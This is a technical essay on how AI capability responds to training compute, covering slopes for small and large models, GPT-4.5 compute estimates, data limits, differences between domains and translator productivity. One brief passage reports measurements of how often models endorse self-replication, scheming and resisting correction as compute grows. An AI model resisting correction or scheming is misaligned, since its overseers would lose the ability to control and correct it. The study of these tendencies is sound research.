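A plot of all models can also look straight because it mixes models from different years. Suppose three successive tenfold increases in compute raise the index by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 units, while better algorithms add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units over the same periods. The best models then gain 0.6 units each time and lie on a straight line, even though the gain from each tenfold increase in compute has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 units.

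Comparing models within one family avoids this problem, but the families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* have only four models each, and Ho and colleagues warn that the true relationship might not be linear. With four points, a bend could easily go unnoticed. If a family's compute spans a factor of 50, with an average slope of 0.168 and a superelasticity of −0.2, the slope falls by more than half, from 0.24 to 0.11. Yet the curve stays within 0.064 units, or about 1.5 ECI points, of a straight line between its ends. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is one ECI point above Claude Opus 4.7.

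A superelasticity of this size would matter for the model of self-sustaining acceleration, where it adds a term to the condition for accelerating capabilities. If past algorithmic progress makes new discoveries neither easier nor harder, a value of −0.2 raises the required research boost per ECI point from about 15 to 18 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case where the superelasticity is clearly negative. Scaling might be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data holds back other practical abilities. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster without a matching acceleration in those abilities.

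### Slopes for small and large models

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from a public leaderboard of open models. They estimated each model's training compute from its parameters and tokens with the usual formula. Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted

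ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + b × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect captures improvements that all developers shared, the developer effect captures lasting differences between developers, and the model effect captures the remaining variation. Dividing b by 2.30 gives the compute elasticity of the odds.

| Sample | Number of models | Gain in log-odds per tenfold compute (standard error) | Elasticity of odds |
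|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 (0.19) | 0.34 |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.89 (0.14) | 0.38 |
| Major developers, below median compute | 61 | 1.10 (0.24) | 0.48 |
| Major developers, above median compute | 61 | 0.47 (0.12) | 0.20 |

Ten times the compute raises a model from 50 to 75 per cent at the slope for smaller models, but only to 61 per cent at the slope for larger ones.

In the index's formula, the elasticity of the odds on a benchmark is the benchmark's fixed steepness times the compute slope k. If k were constant, the elasticity of the odds on MMLU-Pro would be constant too, and the slopes for the two halves would be equal. As a rough guide, if typical models in the two halves differ by a factor of 100 in compute, the slopes imply a superelasticity of ln(0.467/1.096) / ln 100, or about −0.19.

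The slope also affects the study's efficiency estimates. To express an effect as a saving in compute, Mertens and colleagues divide it by the slope, b, and raise 10 to the resulting power. By this method, shared algorithmic progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers. Within a single company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth. All these factors use the overall slope of 0.79. The 7.5-fold gain from shared progress would be 4-fold at the slope for smaller models and 30-fold at the slope for larger ones.

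### How firm the contrast is

The gap between the two slopes is 0.63, about 2.4 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. That would usually be moderately strong evidence, but the standard errors here treat models from the same developer as related, and such standard errors tend to be too small when there are few developers. Each half contains only 61 models from at most ten developers.

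The developer effects also change between the halves. Among smaller models, Microsoft is 1.43 log-odds ahead of DeepSeek at equal compute, equivalent to about 20 times the compute at that half's slope. Among larger models, the lead shrinks to 0.05, equivalent to about 1.3 times the compute. A developer's advantage therefore varies with scale, so the formula cannot subtract the same amount at every scale. Some of the apparent change in the return to compute may come from differences in which developers do well at each model size.

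A check in the same study seems to contradict this contrast, but it is weak evidence for a constant elasticity. Using all 809 models, Mertens and colleagues let the slope differ between their three release periods and got 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80. These estimates rise over time, whereas one would expect them to fall if larger, newer models had a lower slope. However, none of the changes is statistically significant, and the 95 per cent interval for the change between the first and last periods runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. The full sample also consists mostly of small models, many of them variations on the same base models, so the check mainly tests for change over time rather than over scale.

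Errors in the compute figures are a more serious problem because they probably affect the upper half most. Companies rarely publish the parameters and tokens of their largest closed models, so the study uses estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 of them. Random errors in compute flatten the fitted slope because they spread the points sideways without changing the scores. Estimates that are too high for the largest models also flatten it. If a model with 80 times the compute of another appears in the data with 5,000 times as much, the slope between them is about half its true value. Mertens and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the 16 models but did not report separate slopes for the small and large models that remained.

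The test itself could also produce a decline. After the correction for guessing, GPT-4.5 scores 84.6 per cent and Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, scores 30.2 per cent, a gain of 2.54 log-odds. If mislabelled questions limit the highest possible score to 90 per cent, the true gain is 3.43, and the published measure misses about a quarter of it. The study reports similar overall results with other S-shaped curves, but changing the curve does not test for this kind of ceiling.

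It also leaves out ten reasoning models, because training compute does not include the compute they use while answering. This is sensible for measuring a training elasticity, but it means the slope for large models describes an approach to building AI that the leading companies were already moving away from in late 2024. When the reasoning models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on training compute.

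### GPT-4.5 and the share of progress due to scale

The study's headline finding is that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The underlying shares are 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, and the GPT-4.5 share depends heavily on how much compute that model used. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times the compute of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is also 62 times Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 itself, which is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

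The lower estimate is not reliable either. Epoch AI infers the compute of many closed models, apparently including GPT-4.5, from their benchmark scores. For models whose compute is known, this method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using such a figure to measure how scores respond to compute would also be circular. A hardware calculation gives a figure between the two estimates, since a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10^26 operations.

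The next table shows how the result changes with these figures. Counting the contribution of compute from a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP reproduces the published shares of 77 and 88 per cent, so the second column uses the same starting point. The last two columns show how much of the gain since Llama 2 70B comes from compute, a calculation that does not require that starting point.

| Compute assumed for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Share of performance due to compute | Share of gain due to compute, slope 0.79 | Share of gain due to compute, slope 0.47 |
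|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 | 88% | 115% | 68% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 80% | 87% | 51% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 78% | 80% | 47% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 72% | 59% | 35% |

A full re-estimate would also change the slope a little. With any of the three lower figures, the share of performance due to compute is close to or below Llama 2's 77 per cent, so most of the reported rise to 88 per cent disappears. Compute still explains most of the gain if we use the overall slope, but only about a third to a half of it if we use the slope for large models.

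The total gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 is 2.5 log-odds. In the original calculation, compute contributes 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3. Because these add up to more than the total, GPT-4.5's model effect has to be 1.3 lower than Llama 2's, as if it were an unusually inefficient model. Lowering its compute to the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 reduces the contribution of compute by 1.4, which eliminates this shortfall. Keeping the original compute but using the slope for large models reduces it by 1.2, nearly the same amount. The shortfall could therefore reflect either falling returns or an inflated compute figure, and we can't distinguish between them with these data.

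The repeat analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates does not settle the matter, because it overstates the training compute of its best model, DeepSeek V3. The figure used is 10^25.8 FLOP, which equals six times the model's 671 billion parameters times its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. The usual formula should count only those, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Consistent with this, the model is not on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. With the lower figure, compute explains about a quarter of the gain from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3, rather than about four fifths.

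### Where the extra compute goes

The return to compute also depends on whether a developer uses it to add parameters or tokens. In the loss formula with a floor, the size penalty is P = A/N^α and the data penalty is T = B/D^β. One per cent more compute allows either one per cent more parameters, which lowers the reducible loss by αP/(P + T) per cent, or one per cent more tokens, which lowers it by βT/(P + T) per cent.

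At the compute-optimal point, αP equals βT, so the two effects are the same size. Substituting T = αP/β gives

αP / (P + αP/β) = αβ / (α + β) = γ

A small increase in compute therefore lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage whether the developer adds parameters, tokens or both.

This is not true for over-trained models, which are trained on far more text per parameter than is compute-optimal. Developers over-train because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. The Llama 3.1 models, which were all trained on about 15 trillion tokens, have the following elasticities of reducible loss under the refitted Chinchilla constants.

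| Parameters | Reducible loss (nats) | Elasticity when adding parameters | Elasticity when adding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.205 | −0.29 | −0.06 |
| 70 billion | 0.113 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 405 billion | 0.076 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

For the smallest model, one per cent more compute helps five times as much when it goes into parameters as when it goes into text. Across the three models, the elasticity falls by almost a third, from 0.29 to 0.20, although γ is 0.178 for all of them.

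Training a fixed-size model on more tokens reduces loss much less, for the same increase in compute, than balanced scaling of parameters and tokens. Increasing the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model from 160 billion to 15 trillion tokens takes 94 times the compute and lowers its reducible loss from 0.340 to 0.205 nats. Balanced scaling would achieve the same reduction with 17 times the compute.

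Over-training lowers the elasticity only while the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising. If a developer trains every model in a family on 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, parameters and tokens both still grow as the square root of compute, as they would at the optimal ratio when α and β are equal. The loss is higher at every compute budget, but it falls at the same rate as it would with 20 tokens per parameter.

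Scaling also becomes harder when developers run out of new text and have to repeat what they have. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as using new text. After that, the benefit fades. They describe this with an effective number of tokens,

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))]

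where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. Their estimate of R* is about 15, so even endless repetition is worth only about 16 times the unique text.

One per cent more training on repeated text adds 0.88 per cent to D′ after four passes, 0.57 per cent after 16 and 0.21 per cent after 40. If a model is otherwise at its compute-optimal point, its elasticity of reducible loss with respect to further training falls from 0.178 to 0.157, 0.102 and 0.037 respectively.

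Adding parameters without adding data cannot reduce the loss below E + T, because the data penalty T stays fixed. For models trained on 15 trillion tokens, T is about 0.03 nats, which is two fifths of the reducible loss of the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

Better training methods can postpone the decline. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that larger models trained repeatedly on a small amount of text eventually overfit, meaning they learn the training text too closely and get worse at predicting new text. But with a penalty on large parameter values about 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as a power of model size. The return to compute when text is scarce therefore depends partly on methods that developers have only recently had reason to improve.

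Distillation creates a different difficulty, because the usual formula includes the compute used to train the small "student" model but not the larger "teacher" it learns from. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the major developers, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. The lower figure is for Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model to imitate the original. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Including the teacher, Minitron 4B took about six times as much compute as the earlier model at 10^23.1 FLOP. A company that already has the teacher does save compute, but the saving is weak evidence of how capability responds to the total compute used.

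If only the smaller models in a comparison are distilled, the measured slope is too low. Suppose two models differ by a factor of 100 in compute and the true slope is 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase. If distillation makes the smaller model as good as an ordinary model with five times its compute, the measured slope is 0.51. This might partly explain the low slope among large models, since a company's mid-sized models may be distilled from its largest ones.

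Ho and colleagues note that distilled models are hard to exclude because companies often do not disclose distillation. They suggest that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model at its release, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Training on text written by other models causes the same problem, and Ho and colleagues did not know how much of this text recent developers had used.

### Three reasons for a falling elasticity

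A decline in the measured elasticity can come from a floor on the loss, a ceiling on the test score or a real fall in returns to compute. These causes affect forecasts differently, and measuring the same models in several ways can help separate them. The table shows the effect each would have on its own.

| Cause | Elasticity of reducible loss | Slope in log-odds on the current test | Slope in log-odds on a harder test |
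|---|---|---|---|
| Floor in the loss | Constant | Falls gradually | Falls gradually |
| Ceiling in the test | Constant | Falls sharply near the ceiling | Constant |
| Real fall in returns | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The floor shrinks the elasticity of total loss, and it also affects test scores if the log-odds depend on the loss in nats, as in the two-step method of predicting scores. The elasticity of the odds is then proportional to L − E, so its superelasticity is −γ. With the refitted constants this is −0.178, close to the −0.19 suggested by the slopes for small and large models. The contrast that Mertens and colleagues found could therefore arise without a decline in the share of reducible loss that compute removes. The agreement is only suggestive, because the factor of 100 between the halves is an assumption and the loss on MMLU-Pro answers may have a different exponent. But it shows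 that a superelasticity of zero is not the natural default.

A ceiling is easier to detect, because switching to a harder test removes it. The capability index helps here because it includes benchmarks of very different difficulty, but it is less reliable at the top of its range. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models score well on them. This would tend to exaggerate the capability of the models that do, and could make a flattening curve look straight.

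Only the third cause would justify lower forecasts for larger training runs. The Transformer news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from larger training runs, and says that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had found a better use for its compute in the further training that follows the main run, which is enough to explain the change even if the return to larger runs had not fallen. The comparison also covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

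Little can be concluded from GPT-4.5 alone because its training compute is uncertain. It scores 0.32 units above GPT-4o on the original scale of the capability index, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Ignoring any difference in algorithms, the gain per e-fold of compute is 0.61 units if GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 0.15 if it used 3 × 10^26 and 0.07 if it used 4 × 10^27. Compared with the mean slope of 0.168 within model families, GPT-4.5 did far better than expected for its compute under the lowest estimate, about as well as expected under the middle one, and clearly showed falling returns under the highest.

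## How the elasticity differs between capability domains

The same extra compute can improve a model more in one subject than in another. Some of the difference comes from the loss, because each kind of text, image or problem has its own compute exponent. The difference grows when the loss is converted into test scores, and again when people use the models at work.

### Exponents for text, images, video and mathematics

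Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, compared several kinds of data. They trained transformers to predict photographs, videos and computer-generated mathematics problems piece by piece, as a language model predicts text. They then fitted the loss for each kind of data as a floor plus a power of compute. For text they used results from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Those results gave no meaningful estimate of a floor, so the formula for text has none.

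| Data | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the falling part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Text (no floor) | 0.048 | 1.9 million times |
| Photographs, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Photographs, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 140 times |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 59 times |

The first row describes the total loss for text, while the other rows describe the reducible loss, so text looks two to four times less responsive to compute than everything else. The refit of the Chinchilla law, which includes a floor for the loss, gives text an exponent of 0.178, close to the value for mathematics.

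The three rows for photographs use the same pictures at different resolutions, yet their exponents differ by almost a factor of two. The exponents for video and mathematics differ much less. Henighan and colleagues also compressed 64 × 64 pictures into 256 or 1,024 codes and trained models on the codes, which gave exponents of 0.11 and 0.12. An exponent for images therefore depends heavily on how researchers turn an image into tokens.

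The figure for mathematics is the least certain. Only the mathematics models were trained with a penalty on large parameter values, which tends to hurt early in training and help later, and this may have affected the slope. The floor is also uncertain, because it is 0.14 nats in the fit to compute and 0.28 in the fit to model size.

*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports newer exponents for models that generate a picture at successively finer scales. Their average loss falls as the 0.16 power of compute, but the share of image tokens they predict wrongly falls only as the 0.011 power. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 31 per cent and the error rate by 2.5 per cent. Neither fit includes a floor. One likely reason for the gap is that many image tokens are nearly interchangeable, so a model can improve its probabilities without picking the exact token much more often.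 The choice of measure changes the exponent here far more than any difference between domains in the table.

Performance on a task can also keep improving after the loss in its domain has levelled off. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had nearly reached its floor.

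### Converting one exponent into another

If the losses in two domains move together, the exponent of one gives the exponent of the other. Write R_x and R_y for the reducible losses in domains x and y, and suppose that

R_y = K × R_x^κ

where K and κ are constants. If R_x = B × C^(−γ), then

R_y = K × B^κ × C^(−κγ)

The compute exponent in domain y is κγ. The constant K changes the level of the loss but not the exponent.

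*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) estimated κ from 528 models, 88 for each of six text datasets. It paired models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training datasets, and compared each model's loss on the kind of text it was trained on. Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. Both extremes came from pairing StarCoder, a dataset of program code, with SlimPajama, a general mixture of text.

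The fitted formula raises a sum of penalties to a power, so the exponent γ is again αβ/(α+β). With the fitted constants, γ ranges from 0.207 for SlimPajama (general text) to 0.230 for StarCoder (code), so halving the reducible loss takes 28 times the compute for SlimPajama and 20 times for StarCoder. Fitting the Chinchilla formula to the same runs raises the exponent for code to 0.244, a change more than half as large as the difference between code and general text.

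Comparing elasticities of total loss would exaggerate the difference between domains. The fitted loss floor is 0.85 nats per token for code and 2.17 for FineWeb, a collection of web pages. At the compute where models trained on educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) have a reducible loss of 0.5 nats, the fitted total loss is 1.14 nats for code and 2.68 for FineWeb. The elasticities of total loss at that compute are −0.059 for code and −0.041 for FineWeb. The elasticity for code is over 40 per cent larger in magnitude, although the two compute exponents differ by only 7 per cent.

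Test questions vary much more than training texts. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Brandfonbrener and colleagues related the loss on that text to the loss on the correct answers of several benchmarks. Multiplying each κ by the text's own exponent of 0.217 gives the following compute exponents for the answer loss:

- HellaSwag, with κ at 1.08, has an exponent of 0.23.
- The science and technology subjects of MMLU, with κ at 0.53, have an exponent of 0.11.
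- ARC-Easy, with κ at 0.36, has an exponent of 0.08.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a κ below 1 as increasing returns. This is consistent with the low exponents because their description refers to changes in nats, while an elasticity compares percentage changes. On the fitted curve for ARC-Easy, lowering the reducible training loss from 1 to 0.5 nats lowers the answer loss by 2.1 nats per nat of training loss, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the answer loss by 3.2 nats per nat. Both steps halve the reducible training loss, and each removes the same percentage of the reducible answer loss, 22 per cent.

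The low exponent for ARC-Easy also depends on a fitted floor of only 0.07 nats. If the true floor were 1.5 nats, the curve's values at 1 and 0.5 nats of reducible training loss would imply a κ of 0.55, and the exponent would be 0.12. Krajewski and colleagues found an exponent of 0.19 for accuracy on the same benchmark, using a different mixture of training text. The ranking of these three tasks is more reliable than the exact exponents.

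### What shifts the relation between losses

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which training choices change the curve relating one loss to another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are models saved at different stages of training, and varied one ingredient at a time. Changing the training text moved the curve by far the most, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different kind of network, had a minor effect. Model size, the length of text a model can read at once and the optimiser settings made little or no difference.

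A curve can move because only K or the floor changes, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that κ also depends on the training text. They compared the HellaSwag loss of models trained on FineWeb-Edu with that of models trained on other collections. κ was between 0.95 and 1.05 for general web text, and 0.74 for both code and ProofPile 2, a mathematical collection. A developer who trains on code instead of educational web pages can therefore expect a higher floor on HellaSwag and a compute exponent about a quarter lower, roughly 0.17 instead of 0.23.

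### Knowledge and code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that the best model size for a given compute budget differs between domains. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the model sizes with the lowest loss on the answers to factual questions and on programming tasks. Factual questions favoured larger models trained on less text, and programming favoured smaller models trained on more. Because the best size differs, the loss in one domain does not strictly determine the loss in another.

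The training mixture contained about 58 per cent factual documents and 20 per cent code, so the difference might have come from these proportions. Roberts and colleagues tested this at the smallest compute budget by varying the share of code from about 11 to over 80 per cent and the share of factual text from 22 to 85 per cent. A larger share of relevant text raised the best model size for both skills, but at equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, so a model needs more parameters to store them. They lacked the resources to repeat this test at larger budgets.

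These results are compatible with the finding that model size hardly affects the relation between losses, because the loss changes little near the best size. In the smallest-budget experiments, the best size differed by up to almost 50 per cent depending on the text used to measure the loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model 50 per cent too large for its compute budget has a reducible loss only about 1 per cent above the minimum.

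The return to further compute is more sensitive to whether the compute goes to parameters or text. Suppose that the same constants apply to both skills and that a model is 50 per cent too large for code. One per cent more compute lowers its reducible loss on code by 0.20 per cent if it goes to more text, but by 0.15 per cent if it goes to more parameters. If the model is too small for factual questions by the same factor, the two figures are reversed. Two developers who each double their compute could therefore measure different elasticities for code and factual questions only because one enlarged the model and the other trained on more text.

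### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured how the gap between domains changes with compute. They trained 85 models on each of three collections of text, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and divided the loss in one domain by the loss in a reference domain. If both losses are powers of compute, with exponents −a for the domain and −b for the reference, then

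ratio of losses = constant × C^(b − a)

The gap closes if the domain that starts behind has the larger exponent.

The gaps in loss between academic subjects narrowed as training compute increased. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, which combines web pages with rewritten versions of such pages, the loss on MMLU's science and technology questions fell from 2.45 at the smallest compute budget to 1.56 at the largest. The loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to a predicted 1.61, so the gap shrank from 29 per cent to 3 per cent. These figures imply compute elasticities of −0.098 for the science and technology loss and −0.146 for the humanities loss. The gaps also narrowed with the two other training collections, although with one of them the humanities loss was still 12 per cent higher at the end.

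These are elasticities of total loss, because Held and colleagues fitted no floors. If both trends continued, they would cross at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the humanities' lead would then keep growing. A difference in floors could also produce the contrast. With a floor of 1.0 nats for science and 0.63 for the humanities, both reducible losses would have an exponent of 0.21. The experiment shows that compute helped the weaker subject catch up over this range, but not whether the underlying exponents differ.

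The question format also affects how clear such trends are. Compute explained only 28 per cent of the variation in loss with the usual multiple-choice format, in which the model answers with a letter. It explained 61 per cent when Held and colleagues used a format that scores the letter together with the full text of the answer.

More compute narrowed some gaps between varieties of English and widened others. Relative to American English, each tenfold increase in compute improved the loss on written English from Canada by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, but worsened it by 0.3 to 0.8 per cent for Nigeria and 0.5 to 0.9 per cent for Sri Lanka. American English had the lowest loss throughout, but other rankings changed. With one collection, models predicted Singaporean English less well than Nigerian English at small compute budgets and better above 6 × 10^19 FLOP.

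These differences are small. A relative loss of 0.8 per cent per tenfold increase corresponds to a difference in elasticity of about 0.0035, whereas the elasticities for science and the humanities differ by 0.048.

Compute had almost no effect on some other outputs. Held and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives to answers endorsing various risky behaviours. The averages stayed close to 50 per cent for all of them. The probability rose with compute for self-improvement and self-replication, but not for scheming. For resisting correction, it fell by as much as 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, an elasticity of about −0.003.

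*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses the models from Held's team to study how well language models imitate people in social research. Loss fell steadily with compute on all three tasks, but the models were too weak for the study to establish how that loss relates to useful predictions. The result therefore gives an elasticity of loss but not of capability.

### Speed, quality and earnings

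Experiments with professionals measure how compute affects finished work. In 2024, Merali asked 300 professional translators to complete 1,800 tasks in total, using one of thirteen language models or no model. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute raised the translators' speed by 12.3 per cent, their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their earnings per minute by 16.1 per cent.

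The elasticity of earnings per minute is

ln(1.161) / ln(10) ≈ 0.065

and that of speed is about 0.050. The change in grades has no elasticity, because standard deviations measure distance from an average and not from zero. The table sets these figures beside elasticities from earlier sections.

| Output | Compute elasticity |
|---|---|
| Speed of consultants, data analysts and managers | 0.026 |
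| Translators' speed | 0.050 |
| Translators' earnings per minute | 0.065 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy, at a corrected score of 50% | 0.13 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, at a corrected score of 50% | 0.25 |
| Odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro | 0.34 |
| Time horizon on software tasks | 0.62 |

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by 4.2 but translators' earnings per minute by less than 1.2. The gap is partly due to the different units and partly due to what people do with a model's output. A translator still has to read the source, check the draft and correct it. If better models shorten only a sixth of the work, an elasticity of 0.3 for that sixth becomes 0.05 for the whole task.

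The gains from compute were also four times as large for less skilled translators. If that ratio applies to earnings and the two skill groups were equally large, the elasticity of 0.065 is an average of roughly 0.10 for the less skilled and 0.03 for the more skilled. A company with mostly expert translators would then gain much less from a larger model than a company with an equal mix.

Even 0.065 may be too high for an elasticity with algorithms held fixed, because the thirteen models probably differ in algorithms as well as compute.

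### Four explanations

A domain's share of the training text is the explanation for differences in elasticity with the best experimental support. Roberts and colleagues found that increasing the share of code lowered the loss on programming tasks more than moving up to their next compute budget did. Held and colleagues found that models improved faster with compute on varieties of English that had more speakers online, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. The number of speakers is only a proxy for the amount of text, but the pattern held for all three training datasets.

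This complicates comparisons of models released over several years. If a developer raised the share of code along with compute, the measured elasticity for code includes the effect of the new mixture. But the share of training text cannot be the whole explanation, because knowledge and code still had different best model sizes when their shares were equal.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that progress may be faster where answers are easy to check, as in the optimisation of algorithms, many parts of mathematics and coding in general. This is an argument about how AI research might develop, and they do not measure the effect. Ease of checking also cannot explain differences in the loss from ordinary training on text, because the correct next token is always known, whatever the subject. It matters when developers train a model further on its own attempts at tasks, or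 when users can discard wrong answers.

The mix of tasks also matters in that later training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose by 9.52 percentage points per unit of log compute when training combined mathematics and code, and by 5.66 points in the comparison run. According to the study, this slope applies only within the fitted range.

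The number of steps in a task can affect the elasticity of its score, but not the elasticity of −ln p. Yet Krajewski and colleagues found that the exponent for −ln p was three times as large on the mathematics problems of GSM8K as on the factual questions of WebQS. Either the loss per step falls faster in mathematics, or larger models also become better at detecting their mistakes.

To explain the scaling exponent, Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn separate skills in order of how often the training text requires them. Suppose the k-th most common skill occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−a), and a model has room for the n most common skills. Its remaining loss comes from the skills it lacks, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to n^(−a). A domain with many rare skills has a small a, so its loss falls slowly as models grow.

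This fits the low exponent for factual questions, since a great many facts appear in only a few texts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues similarly suggest that some test questions may belong to a rare part of the training text that models learn only when they are large or late in training.

Sharma and Kaplan (2022) started from the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. A model that divides a d-dimensional space into cells needs 2^d times as many cells to halve their width. If the loss falls as the fourth power of the width, it falls as the number of cells to the power −4/d, so data that vary in more ways have a lower exponent. For the photographs of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, Henighan and colleagues found model-size exponents of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.13, which would imply about 17, 18 and 31 dimensions. That order is plausible because finer pictures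 contain more detail, but testing the theory would require measuring the dimension separately instead of calculating it from the exponent.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts an exponent from two separately measured properties of a text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched the measured exponents for models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and on WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia.

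So far this theory explains only β, the exponent in the Chinchilla formula for how loss falls with the amount of training text. The compute exponent, γ, also depends on α, the exponent for model size. If α is 0.35, reducing β from 0.37 to 0.28 lowers γ from 0.18 to 0.16. A similar theory for α would let researchers predict the compute exponent of a new domain without training a series of models on it.

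### Averages over domains

Even if every domain has a constant compute elasticity, an average over domains usually does not. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be capabilities in two domains, with elasticities ε₁ and ε₂, and let s be the first domain's share of their sum, Y₁/(Y₁ + Y₂). The elasticity of the average is

s × ε₁ + (1 − s) × ε₂

If the first domain responds more strongly to compute, s grows with compute, and the elasticity of the average rises toward ε₁.

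The elasticity of the average error instead moves toward the slower domain's, because the domain that improves faster soon contributes little to that average. The table shows an example for two domains with elasticities of 0.3 and 0.1, where capability is the inverse of the error and both domains start at 1. It omits the signs of the elasticities.

| Compute relative to the start | Elasticity of average error | Elasticity of average capability | Elasticity of geometric mean |
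|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the last row, compute seems to have nearly three times as much effect on average capability as on average error, although both columns describe the same two domains. Only the geometric mean, the square root of Y₁ × Y₂, keeps a constant elasticity. It averages the logarithms, so each domain's weight stays the same however far one gets ahead of the other.

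A capability index is closer to the geometric mean because it uses log-odds, but its weights still change as models saturate the easy benchmarks. If the easy benchmarks test mostly knowledge and the harder ones test mostly mathematics and programming, the index's compute slope will gradually move from the slope for knowledge to the slope for mathematics and programming. An analyst could mistake this for a change in the return to compute.

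For some questions, the average elasticity across domains is the wrong quantity to use. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency includes only the narrow capability. If its elasticity were 0.3 and the average over all domains were 0.2, using the average would understate the strength of this feedback loop by a third. Applying 0.3 to the wider economy would overstate the effect there.

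## When training compute goes to reinforcement learning

The exponents for loss describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and a program checks the result. Training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely, which raises the reward, usually the share of problems solved. A model can earn more reward without predicting web pages any better, so the compute exponent γ does not apply.

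The usual formula for training compute fails too, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically trained on 80 graphics processors (GPUs), using 64 to generate attempts and 16 to adjust the model's parameters.

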